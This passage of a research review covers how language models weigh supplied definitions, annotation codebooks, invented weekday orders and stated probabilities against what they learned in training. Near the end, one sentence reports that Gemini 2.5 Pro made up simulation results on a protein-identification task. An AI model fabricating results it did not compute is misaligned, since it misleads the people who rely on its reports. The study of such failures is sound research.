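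One question changes the meaning of AB from "A and B" to "A or B", written A + B. The model must then simplify AB + A′B, where A′ means "not A". Under the new definition, this becomes A + B + A′ + B, which is always true because either A or "not A" must be true. Under the usual definition, it simplifies to B. ChatGPT and Gemini answered B, while Claude used the new definition. On another question, Claude rejected a nonstandard definition of a logic gate that ChatGPT accepted. The test shows that such failures still occurred, but it has too few questions to rank the models or show an effect of size.

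### Possible reasons for the opposite results

The larger PaLM models followed flipped labels more than the smaller ones, but they did worse on Redefine. Since both results come from the same model family, the disagreement must be at least partly due to the tests. Low accuracy means following the prompt in the flipped-label test but ignoring it on Redefine. This difference in scoring does not explain the disagreement, which remains when both results are expressed as the rate at which the model uses the new meaning.

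Instruction tuning is not a sufficient explanation, since both PaLM results come from models without it. Its effects also vary. Tuning made Flan-PaLM less likely to follow flipped labels and steepened the decline on Resisting Correction in two model families. But on NeQA, a tuned version of GPT-3 eventually improved with size while the untuned one did not. Agrawal and Ganapathy's training on arbitrary symbols also made a model much more likely to follow definitions that contradicted its labels. The effect of tuning probably depends on whether it includes tasks in which familiar words have unfamiliar meanings.

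**Forced choice** is a more plausible contributor. Redefine offers the old answer as one of only two options, and seeing it there may make the model more likely to choose it. Stringli and colleagues usually found more anchoring with multiple choice on the hardest questions, and for Llama 405B with swapped constants the rate rose from 53% to 93%. But anchoring also increased with size when the models answered freely, and larger models followed the new meaning more often in the flipped-label test, which also has only two possible answers. The format can therefore increase anchoring, but it can't explain why size has opposite effects in the two tests.

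**Demonstrations and statements** differ in how much evidence they provide. A flipped-label prompt contradicts the usual meaning in all 32 demonstrations, while Redefine does so in one short sentence. A single demonstration stopped or reversed the decline for PaLM, which supports this explanation. Demonstrations also produced the lowest rate of anchoring for half of the models Stringli and colleagues tested. But statements alone can be enough for newer models. In Farajidizaji and Raina's experiments, larger Qwen models were much better at following a written instruction to choose a wrong answer. However, that instruction changed the model's task without redefining any words, which may be easier.

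**The strength of the prior** also differs between tasks and models. Stringli and colleagues found less anchoring with units of measurement than with constants, perhaps because models see the exact conversion values less often in calculations. A strong prior can affect how a model reads a definition even when the model accepts it. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) describes 78 cases in which two reasoning models accepted a faulty definition that at least one other model rejected. The paper suggests that the reasoning models filled in missing information from what they already knew. These cases alone don't show that reasoning models are worse at the task, because there may be as many in which only the reasoning models noticed the fault. *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (2026) reports that models annotating text also change their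 answers when given wrong definitions, but that what they have already learned limits the change.

The last two explanations work well together. Suppose that the prompt pulls the model towards the new meaning with strength e and the prior pulls it towards the old one with strength p. If these are measured in log-odds, the probability that the model uses the new meaning is

1 / (1 + exp(p − e)).

Both e and p can grow with model size, and the result depends on which grows more. With invented numbers:

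| Test | Model | Prompt, e | Prior, p | Probability of new meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence redefines π | Small | 0.5 | 0.2 | 57% |
| One sentence redefines π | Large | 2 | 3 | 27% |
| 32 demonstrations with flipped labels | Small | 1 | 1.5 | 38% |
| 32 demonstrations with flipped labels | Large | 4 | 3 | 73% |

In this example the prompt influences the large model more than the small one in both tests, but the large model follows the new meaning less often on Redefine because its prior has grown even more. A decline with size therefore doesn't show that larger models use a definition less. The small model's result for π might also come from copying, which this formula would count as influence of the prompt.

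Neither of the 2023 studies measured e and p separately. A study could do so by asking each model the same question in four ways: with no redefinition, with a neutral symbol in place of the familiar one, with a stated redefinition, and with demonstrations of the redefinition. Comparing the results across sizes within one model family would show whether larger models gain more from the statement itself, and how much of that gain their stronger priors cancel.

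## Annotation codebooks applied by current models

Social scientists often need a language model to use an ordinary word in a special sense. To study protest, for example, they turn thousands of news reports into data by sorting the events into categories. A codebook names the categories, defines each one and gives rules for hard cases, so it is a long task definition that consists mostly of label definitions. Because human coders need training and a lot of time to apply a codebook, researchers increasingly use language models instead.

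Annotated data lose much of their value if the model relies on its own notion of "protest" instead of the codebook's definition. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) uses a codebook called PLOVER, which classifies what one political actor does to another. A prisoner going on hunger strike against the security forces is a protest, but only announcing the strike is a threat, and ending it after negotiations is "yielding". A model that reacts to the words "hunger strike" may label all three reports as protests, and a researcher would then count one strike three times.

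### What a codebook adds

He and colleagues had four models of 7B to 9B parameters sort 1,033 examples into 15 event types. The models' mean macro-F1 (which weights all categories equally) was 0.457 when the prompt gave only the names of the types. Short definitions raised it to 0.574, and an enriched codebook with examples and rules for hard cases raised it to 0.633. One of the added rules was that peacekeepers sent to help count as aid rather than as a military mobilization. On the simpler question of whether an event was cooperation or conflict, the enriched codebook raised the score only from 0.893 to 0.914, because the names already make that distinction clear.

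One labelled example per event type, without definitions, raised the score on the 15 types only to 0.490. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, a couple of demonstrations replaced most of the benefit of a definition. A single example probably can't show the boundaries between event types. But the prompted models also failed to use much of what the codebook offers. An earlier system built for this codebook, with hand-written test sentences and a decision tree, scored 0.824.

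The models' answers also depended on the order of the codebook entries, which should not matter. When He and colleagues reversed the order on a subset of 312 examples, 21.2% of the answers changed with the enriched codebook and 25.5% with the short definitions. Accuracy with the enriched codebook rose only from 0.619 to 0.625, so a researcher who checked only accuracy would not notice that about a fifth of the answers had changed.

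Sainz, García-Ferrero and colleagues had already trained models to follow such guidelines in *GoLLIE* (2023). They worked on information extraction, where a model has to find every mention of, say, a person in a text. Datasets disagree about what to include, and some count pronouns as persons while others don't. They trained Code Llama, a family of Meta models for programming, on news and biomedical datasets with the annotation guidelines in the prompt. They sometimes replaced the category names with placeholders so that the model had to use the definitions. They then tested it on datasets it had not been trained on, mostly from other fields.

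A 7B model trained and tested without guidelines had an average F1 score of 42.3 out of 100, and one trained and tested with them scored 55.3. With guidelines, the 13B model scored 56.0 and the 34B model 57.2. Guidelines added 13 points at 7B, while increasing the model size almost fivefold, from 7B to 34B, added about two. But the main results include a model without guidelines only at 7B, so they don't show whether larger models gain more from guidelines. The 7B model scored 49.9 without the lists of typical examples in the guidelines, so part of the gain came from those lists.

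Guidelines made almost no difference on datasets that the model had trained on, where the average score was 73.3 without them and 73.0 with them. The training examples had evidently already taught the model each dataset's rules. Some of these rules later caused errors. For example, political parties counted as organizations in the training data, and the model often kept labelling them that way even when the new guidelines had a separate category for parties.

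### Moving definitions to other labels

A better score with a codebook doesn't prove that the model applies the definitions as written. Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* by attaching every definition to a different label. They used three political datasets that Halterman and Keith (2026) had prepared for *Codebook LLMs*, a study of language models as measuring tools. According to Mishra and colleagues, Halterman and Keith had already found that swapping labels or replacing them with generic ones can change performance substantially.

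One dataset contains sentences from party manifestos. In its codebook, the label "free market economy" covers favourable mentions of free-market capitalism. Suppose the rearranged codebook attaches this definition to the label "law and order", and the model has to classify the invented sentence "Free enterprise is the surest road to prosperity."

| Model's answer | How the test counts it |
|---|---|
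| Law and order | Follows the supplied definition |
| Free market economy | Keeps the original label |
| Democracy | Other label |
| No recognizable label | Invalid |

Any clarifications and examples move together with their definition. Mishra and colleagues tried ten such rearrangements on 1,000 documents from each dataset. The results for Mistral-7B, in percent, were:

| Dataset | Labels | Follows definition | Keeps original | Other label | Invalid |
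|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US protest reports | 8 | 10.8 | 55.8 | 32.4 | 1.1 |
| Political violence in Pakistan | 12 | 12.9 | 20.9 | 65.3 | 0.9 |
| Party manifestos | 49 | 3.2 | 30.3 | 57.9 | 8.6 |

Picking labels at random would match the supplied definition in about 12.5%, 8.3% and 2.0% of cases. Adherence was therefore no better than chance on the protest reports and only slightly better on the other two datasets. However, a model that accepted every new definition would still misjudge some documents, so its adherence would be well below 100%. With the unaltered codebook, Mistral-7B's weighted F1, which counts common categories more heavily, was 0.658 on the protest reports, 0.548 on the violence reports and 0.404 on the manifestos. About 40% is therefore a fairer benchmark than 100% for the 3.2% adherence on the manifestos.

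The moved definitions still affected the answers. On the violence reports, the model kept the original label only 20.9% of the time, far less often than its ordinary score would suggest. Most of its answers matched neither the old label nor the new one, so the conflict between labels and definitions seems to have disrupted its answers, which would not happen if it had ignored the codebook. On the protest reports, it kept the original label 55.8% of the time, much closer to its ordinary performance. Names such as "rally" and "march" may be so clear that the model hardly needs a definition.

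Further training on documents labelled by people made the models more accurate but generally no better at following the supplied definitions. Mishra and colleagues trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B separately on each dataset and repeated the test. In all six cases the models kept the original label more often, by between 4.6 and 29.4 percentage points. They followed the supplied definition less often on the protest reports, and the only reliable increase was 2.0 points, for Llama on the manifestos. This training rewards a model for learning one fixed set of meanings, whereas Agrawal and Ganapathy's method, which greatly improved adherence, kept changing what the labels stood for.

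### Differences between larger and smaller models

The earliest of these experiments suggested that larger models follow definitions more than smaller models do when the definitions are moved to different labels. In *Can Large Language Models Follow Concept Annotation Guidelines?*, Fonseca and Cohen (2023) had models sort sentences from chemistry papers by role, such as background or conclusion, and sentences from company reports by the kind of capital they describe. Removing the definitions lowered accuracy by an average of 3.7% on the scientific sentences and 8.2% on the financial ones. They then attached each definition to a different label but kept the original answer key, so a model that followed the new definitions would lose accuracy.

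With the new definitions, Llama-2 7B and 13B scored about the same as before, while Llama-2 70B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored lower. Fonseca and Cohen conclude that only the larger models adapted to the new definitions. However, Falcon-180B behaved like the small Llama models despite having more than twice as many parameters as Llama-2 70B. A drop in accuracy can also come from confusion, as Mistral-7B's answers on the violence reports show. Fonseca and Cohen found that, for sentences reporting results, GPT-3.5 gave the new label about half the time when it was "background" but only 7% of the time when it was "conclusion".

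Mishra and colleagues' comparison of two Llama models gives less support to the idea. It covers 200 documents per dataset and a single rearrangement:

| Dataset | Follows definition, 8B | Follows definition, 70B | Keeps original, 8B | Keeps original, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US protest reports | 28.0% | 24.5% | 45.5% | 57.0% |
| Political violence in Pakistan | 18.0% | 24.5% | 32.5% | 45.0% |
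| Party manifestos | 7.0% | 0.0% | 31.5% | 49.5% |

The larger model followed the definitions more often on one dataset and less often on two. The differences on the protest and violence reports are too small to mean much, because the choice of rearrangement alone can shift the rate by several percentage points. For example, Mistral-7B followed the definitions on the violence reports 6.0% of the time with this rearrangement and 12.9% on average across all ten. The two Llama models also belong to different releases, Llama 3 and Llama 3.3, so they differ in training as well as size.

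The increase in original labels is more consistent, but some of it may reflect better classification. A model that recognizes more documents correctly has more opportunities to give either the original label or the new one. Among answers that match one of the two, the share that follows the definition is 38% for the 8B model and 30% for the 70B model on the protest reports, 36% and 35% on the violence reports, and 18% and 0% on the manifestos. Even with this correction, the larger model doesn't appear to give definitions more weight.

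A smaller change to the codebook produced a different result. Mishra and colleagues swapped just two labels in each dataset, for example "protest" with "rally" or "assassination" with "terrorism", and scored the answers against the new meanings:

| Dataset | Mistral-7B, ordinary | Mistral-7B, swapped | Llama-3.3-70B, ordinary | Llama-3.3-70B, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US protest reports | 0.658 | 0.349 | 0.652 | 0.470 |
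| Political violence in Pakistan | 0.548 | 0.245 | 0.704 | 0.562 |
| Party manifestos | 0.404 | 0.325 | 0.485 | 0.420 |

The protest reports are the most useful here, because about 87% of them are in a swapped category. On the other two datasets, the swap leaves about half or more of the documents unaffected, so the scores partly measure ordinary accuracy. Some correct answers are also accidental, since a model that mistakes a rally for a protest will give the right label after the swap. But the two models did about equally well on the protest reports with the ordinary codebook, so such accidents don't easily explain the 70B model's higher score. The 70B model probably followed the swap more often than Mistral-7B. A swap between two similar words may be much easier to follow than a codebook in which every label has the wrong definition.

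### The benefit of an unaltered codebook

On the violence reports, adding the unaltered codebook to a list of labels raised weighted F1 from 0.449 to 0.548 for Mistral-7B and from 0.591 to 0.704 for the 70B model. On the protest reports, it lowered both models' scores slightly, from 0.665 to 0.658 and from 0.664 to 0.652. On the manifestos, the scores rose from 0.394 to 0.404 and from 0.443 to 0.485, but there the codebook prompt also narrowed the choice from 49 labels to the 30 whose entries most resembled the sentence being classified.

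The table below removes that advantage by showing all 49 labels both times. It also gives the codebook's benefit when the prompt already contains the 8 to 20 labelled documents most similar to the one in question:

| Dataset | Mistral-7B, no demonstrations | 70B, no demonstrations | Mistral-7B, demonstrations | 70B, demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US protest reports | −0.007 | −0.013 | −0.026 | −0.051 |
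| Political violence in Pakistan | +0.100 | +0.113 | +0.017 | −0.002 |
| Party manifestos | −0.007 | +0.029 | +0.022 | −0.031 |

Without demonstrations, the larger model gained slightly more from the codebook than the smaller one did on two of the three datasets. With demonstrations, it gained less on all three, which reversed the effect of size on two datasets. The codebook also clearly lowered the larger model's score on two datasets when demonstrations were included. Yin and colleagues, who always included two demonstrations, found that the benefit grew with model size. But their demonstrations did not vary with the input, while the demonstrations here were chosen for their similarity to it and were far more informative. A simple vote among the documents retrieved as demonstrations, without a language model, scored 0.760 on the violence reports, compared with 0.774 for Mistral-7B with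 both the codebook and the demonstrations.

On the violence reports, too, the codebook improved both models by about 0.1, even though they followed moved definitions in only 12.9% and 24.5% of cases.

Comparisons within model families don't settle the matter. *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* covers nine models that had to decide whether online messages were toxic, hateful or offensive, depending on the dataset. Each dataset has its own definition. Average accuracy for two pairs of models was:

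| Model | No definition | Dataset's definition | Benefit in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.7% | 80.1% | 3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 79.8% | 82.1% | 2.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 80.5% | 81.3% | 0.8 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 78.0% | 81.0% | 3.0 |

The larger Llama model benefited less than the smaller one, while the larger Mistral model benefited more. Additional instructions or examples corrected 37.5% of initial mistakes for Llama-3.1-8B and 31.3% for the 70B model, but 31.6% for Mistral-7B and 44.2% for the 24B model. Over all nine models the rate was 34.8%, and it fell to 20.8% for mistakes a model made with more than 90% stated confidence.

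Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy was 1.7 points lower with definitions borrowed from other datasets than with no definition, while the 8B model's was 0.3 points higher. The larger Llama model may have been more responsive to the definitions, whether they helped or hurt. However, the larger Mistral model did not show the same drop, and its accuracy rose by 2.7 points with borrowed definitions.

### Reasons for the conflicting conclusions

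Mohammadi and colleagues seem to contradict the results for moved definitions. They conclude from their experiments with swapped definitions that models generally put the supplied definition ahead of what they learned in training, though in their abstract they more cautiously describe models as often falling back on what they already know. The meaning of their scores depends on the answer key, which they don't state clearly.

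One of their examples suggests that they scored answers against the usual labels. Llama 3 chose whichever label was given the definition of "neutral", and they call its answer a misclassification when that label was not "neutral" itself. If they scored all the answers this way, their results largely agree with those of Mishra and colleagues. If they instead scored answers by the swapped definitions, Mistral-7B's scores on textual entailment, 0.51 with the correct definitions and 0.48 with swapped ones, would mean that it followed both almost equally well. That would be very hard to reconcile with the low adherence of a later version of the same model in Mishra and colleagues' test.

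The definitions in the entailment task were also nearly circular. "Entailment" applies if the first sentence entails the second, and "contradiction" applies if the second contradicts the first. These definitions add almost nothing to the label names, and when they are swapped between labels, they still contain the original names. This may be one reason even correct definitions lowered every model's score on this task, from 0.86 to 0.80 for GPT-4 and from 0.57 to 0.32 for Mistral-7B. On hate speech, where the definitions were more informative, all four models improved. GPT-4 gained only 0.03, while the three models with 3.8B to 8B parameters gained 0.06 to 0.11.

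Mohammadi and colleagues also suggest that smaller models are generally more sensitive to definitions. GPT-4 did change least when they added correct definitions to these two tasks. But on three of their four tasks, swapping the definitions lowered GPT-4's score more than any smaller model's. Some of the smaller models started with scores close to zero, so their scores could not fall much. OpenAI has also not disclosed GPT-4's size.

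Old names left in the prompt are a more general problem for these tests. He and colleagues also moved their definitions to other labels, and the models' weighted F1 against the new meanings was only 0.081 with the enriched codebook. They warn that they renamed only the heading of each entry. The instructions still contained rules such as "convict and arrest" = COERCE, some definitions mentioned other categories by their old names, and the sample answers still used the original labels. A model that followed those parts of the prompt would lose points. The test therefore can't show how much of the low score came from the labels' familiar meanings and how much from contradictory instructions.

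The models did much better when the labels had no meaning of their own. When names such as "LABEL_1" replaced the real ones, the weighted F1 was 0.519 with the enriched codebook and 0.152 with labelled examples but no definitions. The models must therefore have used the definitions, even though some old names remained in this version too. Similarly, Fonseca and Cohen found that models with 70B parameters or more did about as well with invented labels such as "Snizzlewump" as with the real names, provided that the prompt defined them. A model with low adherence after a swap may therefore still be good at using definitions, as the explanation in terms of prompt and prior predicts.

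Demonstrations can make it much easier for a model to adopt new label meanings, as they did with flipped labels. Mishra and colleagues gave every definition a different label but added demonstrations that still had the old ones. Mistral-7B's weighted F1 against the new meanings was between 0.021 and 0.025. It rose to between 0.485 and 0.704 when they relabelled the same demonstrations to match the definitions. The model may still not have been following the definitions. A vote among similar documents does at least as well with the ordinary labels, so the model could have reached these scores by copying the labels of similar demonstrations.

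The kind of conflict also matters. *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* keeps the labels but replaces the definition with a related one from another dataset. These definitions range from narrow ones, which cover only messages that attack people for their identity, such as their race or religion, to broad ones that include anything rude or discouraging. Compared with the dataset's own labels, models flagged 7 to 12 percentage points too few messages with the narrow definitions and 9 to 13 points too many with the broadest ones. Models can evidently narrow or widen a familiar category when instructed to. Codebooks usually require this, so tests in which "law and order" means capitalism may make models look less useful for annotation than they are. Mishra and colleagues also note that their test doesn't measure whether a model can learn new category boundaries.

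A model's prior understanding of a term still matters when a definition only adjusts a familiar meaning. In the same study, the researchers asked each model to explain in its own words what makes a message toxic, and measured how similar the explanation was to each dataset's definition. Models with a more similar explanation tended to be more accurate on that dataset. The correlation was 0.41 across 54 pairs of models and datasets, after allowing for some datasets being harder than others. It remained positive when the prompt included the definition, so supplying the text did not remove the advantage of already agreeing with it. This is only a correlation, and the models with more similar explanations may have been better in other ways. Even so, comparing a model's explanation with the definition is a simple check that researchers can run before they label thousands of documents. The models'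 stated confidence does not provide such a check, because it averaged between 85% and 91% whether the definition was the right one or a borrowed one.

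## Synthetic tests with invented orders and stated probabilities

With a real codebook, nobody knows exactly how much a definition should change a model's answers, because the label names already carry some of the meaning and many documents are ambiguous. Two studies from 2026 avoid these problems with artificial tasks, one about the order of the weekdays and the other about predicting numbers. In both, the researchers know what information the description gives the model, so they can calculate how a model would answer if it used the description fully.

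### Weekdays in a scrambled order

David and Fomin (2026), in *Context Is King*, told models that the calendar had changed and that "the normal order does NOT apply". The prompt then listed the weekdays in a random new order, with the last day followed by the first. Suppose the order is Wednesday, Monday, Friday, Sunday, Tuesday, Saturday, Thursday. Monday is then three steps from Tuesday and next to Friday.

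David and Fomin looked mainly at the models' internal states, the long lists of numbers that a model computes for each word as it processes a prompt. Earlier research had found that these states place the weekdays roughly in a circle, in calendar order. To find out whether a stated order rearranges the circle, they did the following:

1. Give the model the new order and a question such as "What is 2 steps after Monday?", and record its internal state just before it answers, three quarters of the way through its layers.
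2. Repeat this with six phrasings and with one to six steps, and average the 36 states to get a single point for Monday. Do the same for the other days.
3. Subtract the average of all seven points from each point, because the states have a large component in common that hides the differences.
4. Calculate the distance between each pair of days as 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their points.
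5. Rank the 21 pairs by this distance, rank them again by the number of steps between the days in the stated order, and correlate the two rankings.

For days in positions i and j of a cycle of N days, the number of steps between them is the smaller of |i − j| and N − |i − j|. A correlation of 1 means the internal distances match the stated order perfectly, and a correlation near 0 means they are unrelated to it. The same calculation with the usual calendar order measures how much of the original circular arrangement remains.

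David and Fomin tested four Gemma 4 models from Google, three Qwen3.5 models and Llama-3.1-8B, all of them instruction-tuned. The average correlations over ten random orders were:

| Model | Weekdays, stated order | Weekdays, natural order | Months, stated order | Months, natural order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-E2B (about 2B) | 0.60 | −0.06 | 0.59 | 0.23 |
| Gemma-E4B (about 4B) | 0.72 | 0.06 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
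| Gemma-12B | 0.81 | −0.03 | 0.54 | 0.14 |
| Gemma-31B | 0.87 | −0.03 | 0.81 | 0.05 |
| Qwen-4B | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| Qwen-9B | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.19 |
| Qwen-27B | 0.67 | −0.01 | 0.71 | 0.12 |

Llama-3.1-8B built almost no map of the stated order, with a correlation of 0.08. The stated order clearly dominates in Gemma-31B. It also dominates in the smallest Gemma model, though the map there is rougher.

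David and Fomin report that the correlation rises with size within each family, but this is true only of the weekdays in Gemma and the months in Qwen. On the weekdays, Qwen-9B did worse than Qwen-4B and mostly kept the natural order, although it followed the stated order of the months. Gemma's results for the months hardly changed between 2B and 12B. The model family also matters a great deal, since Gemma-2B represented the new week far better than Qwen-9B.

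In the two largest models, the new circle appeared even when the prompt only mentioned a day or asked for a short story, so it does not require a question about the order. It does not depend on instruction tuning either, since the untuned version of Gemma-31B reached 0.62 on the months.

David and Fomin arranged unrelated nouns such as "apple" and "river" in an invented family tree to remove the influence of familiar orders. In Gemma-31B and Qwen-27B, the internal distances reflected each word's level in the tree, with correlations of 0.73 and 0.63 for the deepest trees. The 2B Gemma model showed no such structure. These words had no familiar order to override, so strong priors can't be the only reason that small models do worse.

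A stated order also had a stronger effect than examples had in an earlier experiment. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, gave Llama-3.1-8B pairs of neighbouring days from a scrambled week without stating the rule. The usual circle remained the most prominent pattern in the model's internal states, and the new one was weaker. The model still predicted neighbours well when given enough pairs. So an 8B Llama model can adopt a new order of the week from examples, even though a model of the same size and release built almost no map from a written rule. The two studies read the internal states at different points in the prompt, which may explain part of the contrast.

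### Replacing one day with another

A model can represent a structure internally without using it. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) tested four models of 4B to 27B parameters after they read a long walk across a grid of unrelated words. The models' internal states came to reflect the grid. But when they had to work out a simple rule from examples, such as moving two squares down, and apply it to another word, they were right only about 40% of the time on the smallest grid. Some exceeded 75% when the prompt stated each word's coordinates.

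To test whether the weekday map affects a model's answers, David and Fomin used activation patching, which replaces part of a model's internal state while it is working. With the order given earlier, one trial would go like this:

1. Ask for the day one step after Monday. The correct answer is Friday.
2. Take the internal state that the model computes for "Tuesday" in the same prompt.
3. At one layer, overwrite the state for "Monday" in the question with the state for "Tuesday", and let the model finish.
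4. Check whether it answers "Saturday", the day after Tuesday in the stated order.

With the usual calendar order in the prompt, the same replacement should produce "Wednesday". David and Fomin tried all 42 ordered pairs of days with two scrambled orders, and repeated the test at nine depths in the network. As a control, they wrote the same numbers over a different word, which should not change the answer. They counted a result as clean if some deep layer gave the expected answer at least 90% of the time and the control did so less than 20% of the time. The table shows the success rate at each model's best layer, where guessing would give about 14%:

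| Model | Stated order | Natural order | Clean result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-E2B | 90% | 0% | No |
| Gemma-E4B | 89% | 48% | No |
| Gemma-12B | 100% | 100% | Yes |
| Gemma-31B | 100% | 100% | Yes |
| Qwen-4B | 73% | 100% | No |
| Qwen-9B | 89% | 100% | No |
| Qwen-27B | 100% | 100% | Yes |

Only the larger models gave a clean result, and the small Gemma and Qwen models failed in different ways. In the small Qwen models, patching worked perfectly with the natural order and less well with the stated one, as one would expect if they had trouble with new definitions. In the 2B Gemma model, patching worked better with the stated order than with the natural one. Its failure with the natural order suggests that the test partly measures where and how a model stores the day in the question, as well as whether it can use a new order.

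The successful patches show that these models combine the day in the question with whichever order the prompt gives. The models could do this without using the circle, by finding the patched day in the prompt's ordered list and copying the next one. David and Fomin acknowledge that they identified the day's internal state, but not the geometric pattern, as a cause of the answer.

The models' answers to longer questions also suggest that they can't jump directly to a position on the circle. Gemma-31B and Qwen-27B always answered one-step questions correctly, but across questions of one to six steps they were right only 57% and 44% of the time when they had to answer immediately. They had little trouble with the same questions about the ordinary week. When prompted to work through the new order one step at a time, their accuracy rose to 100% and 99%.

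Both measures in this study are continuous, so the differences between models can't come from the all-or-nothing scoring that critics blame for some apparent jumps in ability. But the label "clean" depends on cut-offs, and two models peaked one percentage point below the 90% line. David and Fomin say that clean results begin over a range of sizes rather than at a sharp point. They had only four Gemma models and three Qwen models to locate that range, and one Llama model, which isn't enough to show an effect of size.

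### The value of a description in demonstrations

Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?*, measure a description by the number of demonstrations it replaces. They call this its effective sample size, a term from statistics. Suppose that a model sees a description and n demonstrations. If n\* is the number of demonstrations at which the model would make equally large errors without the description, then

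effective sample size = n\* − n.

If a description with 4 demonstrations works as well as 40 demonstrations alone, it is worth 36 demonstrations. The measure also applies roughly to the 3B models of Wang and colleagues described earlier. The models scored 45.0 with only a definition, 43.9 with only one demonstration and 49.3 with only two, so the definition was worth about 1.2 demonstrations. They scored 52.4 with the definition and one demonstration, compared with 49.8 for four demonstrations alone, so in that case the definition was worth more than three demonstrations.

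In Nguyen and colleagues' main task, a language model predicts the next number in a series. The numbers vary around a hidden mean with a standard deviation of 60, which the prompt states. The description adds that the mean itself comes from a normal distribution, for example one with a mean m of 510 and a standard deviation of 10. This distribution is the Bayesian prior, meaning the distribution held before seeing any data, not something the model learned in training.

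The more precise the description, the more weight it deserves. Its precision c, counted in demonstrations, is the squared ratio of the two standard deviations:

c = (60 / 10)² = 36.

With n demonstrations whose average is ȳ, the ideal Bayesian prediction is

(cm + nȳ) / (c + n).

If four demonstrations average 540, the prediction is (36 × 510 + 4 × 540) / 40 = 513. If the description had given a standard deviation of 30, c would be 4 and the prediction would be 525. A model that uses the whole description must therefore account for the stated uncertainty as well as the number 510.

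With n demonstrations, the ideal prediction's expected squared error is about 3,600/n without the description and 3,600/(c + n) with it. The description is therefore worth about c demonstrations, since the prediction needs that many more to reach the same error without it. Nguyen and colleagues used 200 series and took the median of the description's values at one, two and four demonstrations. For descriptions with c = 36, the ideal prediction's median was 34.6 demonstrations.

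### The effect of reasoning

Six models made the same predictions. Five of them did so twice, once answering immediately and once with reasoning, which means writing out intermediate steps before the answer. The sixth, Claude Haiku 5.5, always had reasoning available. The table gives the results for c = 36. The errors are root-mean-square errors with four demonstrations:

| Model | Value without reasoning | Value with reasoning | Error without reasoning | Error with reasoning |
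|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal prediction | 34.6 | 34.6 | 9.3 | 9.3 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 10 | 35 | 18.4 | 9.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.8 | 35 | 18.1 | 9.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2.0 | 35 | 24.0 | 9.3 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 5.5 | Undefined | 26.0 | 9.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 2.7 | Undefined | 23.7 | 11.0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Not tested | 28 | Not tested | 10.1 |

Without reasoning, no model got even a third of the ideal value from the description. With reasoning, the first four models in the table predicted almost as well as the ideal. The value is undefined for two models because Nguyen and colleagues tried up to 64 demonstrations, and no number of them brought those models' errors as low as the description did. Of the last two models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b fell short because it sometimes made arithmetic mistakes, and Haiku 5.5 fell short because it made large errors when it had only one demonstration.

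Reasoning changes how much computation a model does before it answers, but not its number of parameters. Opus 4.6 gives the cleanest comparison because its two runs differed only in this setting, while the open models' runs also differed in software and some other settings. With reasoning, the value of the description to Opus 4.6 rose from about 6 demonstrations to 35. A model's size therefore can't be the only thing that determines how well it uses a description. The 9B Qwen model with reasoning also made much smaller errors than the 31B Gemma model without it.

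The only two models from the same family show the same trend. In a larger run of 2,000 series without reasoning, the description helped Gemma 4 12B as much as 1.8 demonstrations and Gemma 4 31B as much as 1.4. Training can also matter more than size. Nguyen and colleagues trained networks of only 9.5M parameters on a related prediction task, and in nearly every setting these came within 0.3 demonstrations of the ideal value. The networks performed only this task and received the description as a list of numbers rather than a sentence, but they show that combining a description with demonstrations doesn't in itself require a large network. Training on Yang and colleagues' definition exercises also made a 1.7B model better at using made-up labels.

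Size may still affect how well a model can reason. Olmo 3 7B Think, a small model that always reasons, got a value of only 6.2 from the c = 36 descriptions. When given four demonstrations, it repeated the description's mean without using them in about half of the replies that Nguyen and colleagues examined. But Qwen3.5 9B, which is only slightly larger, did almost perfectly, so training probably explains much of the difference here too.

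The task also requires a weighted average, which is hard to calculate without writing anything down. Poor results without reasoning could therefore reflect weak arithmetic more than a failure to take in the description. To check whether the models used the stated uncertainty, Nguyen and colleagues kept the accurate means but gave their standard deviation as 30 instead of 10. This lowered the ideal value from 34.6 to 13.7. With reasoning, the values for GPT-6 Sol, Opus 4.6 and Gemma 4 31B fell to between 11 and 14. Without reasoning, Opus 4.6 still responded to the stated uncertainty. Its value fell by about half, while the value for gpt-oss-20b hardly changed.

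Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found a similar effect of reasoning on a different task. Models had to identify an invented protein from a series of measurements, and the prompt stated all the relevant probabilities. Without reasoning, all five models ended up giving the correct protein a probability more than 30 percentage points below the ideal. With reasoning, Gemma 4 31B matched the ideal throughout. In a harder version that required simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro set up the problem correctly but made up the simulation results. It came close to the ideal once it could run code.

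Models that answer without reasoning often give demonstrations too much weight compared with a description. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) told models how biased a coin was and then showed them a series of flips, which outweighed the stated bias. Larger models don't necessarily weigh such evidence better. In *BayesBench* (2026), larger models distinguished coins with different biases more clearly than smaller models did, but they often became far too confident about the next flip.

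### Descriptions that may be wrong

An instruction may be out of date or meant for another task, so following it as closely as possible isn't always best. Nguyen and colleagues calculate how much a model should discount it. In one example, the task is to learn five unknown numbers, and a very precise description is worth about 106 demonstrations before the model has seen any. If there is a 10% chance that the description has nothing to do with the task, its value drops to 4.7 demonstrations.

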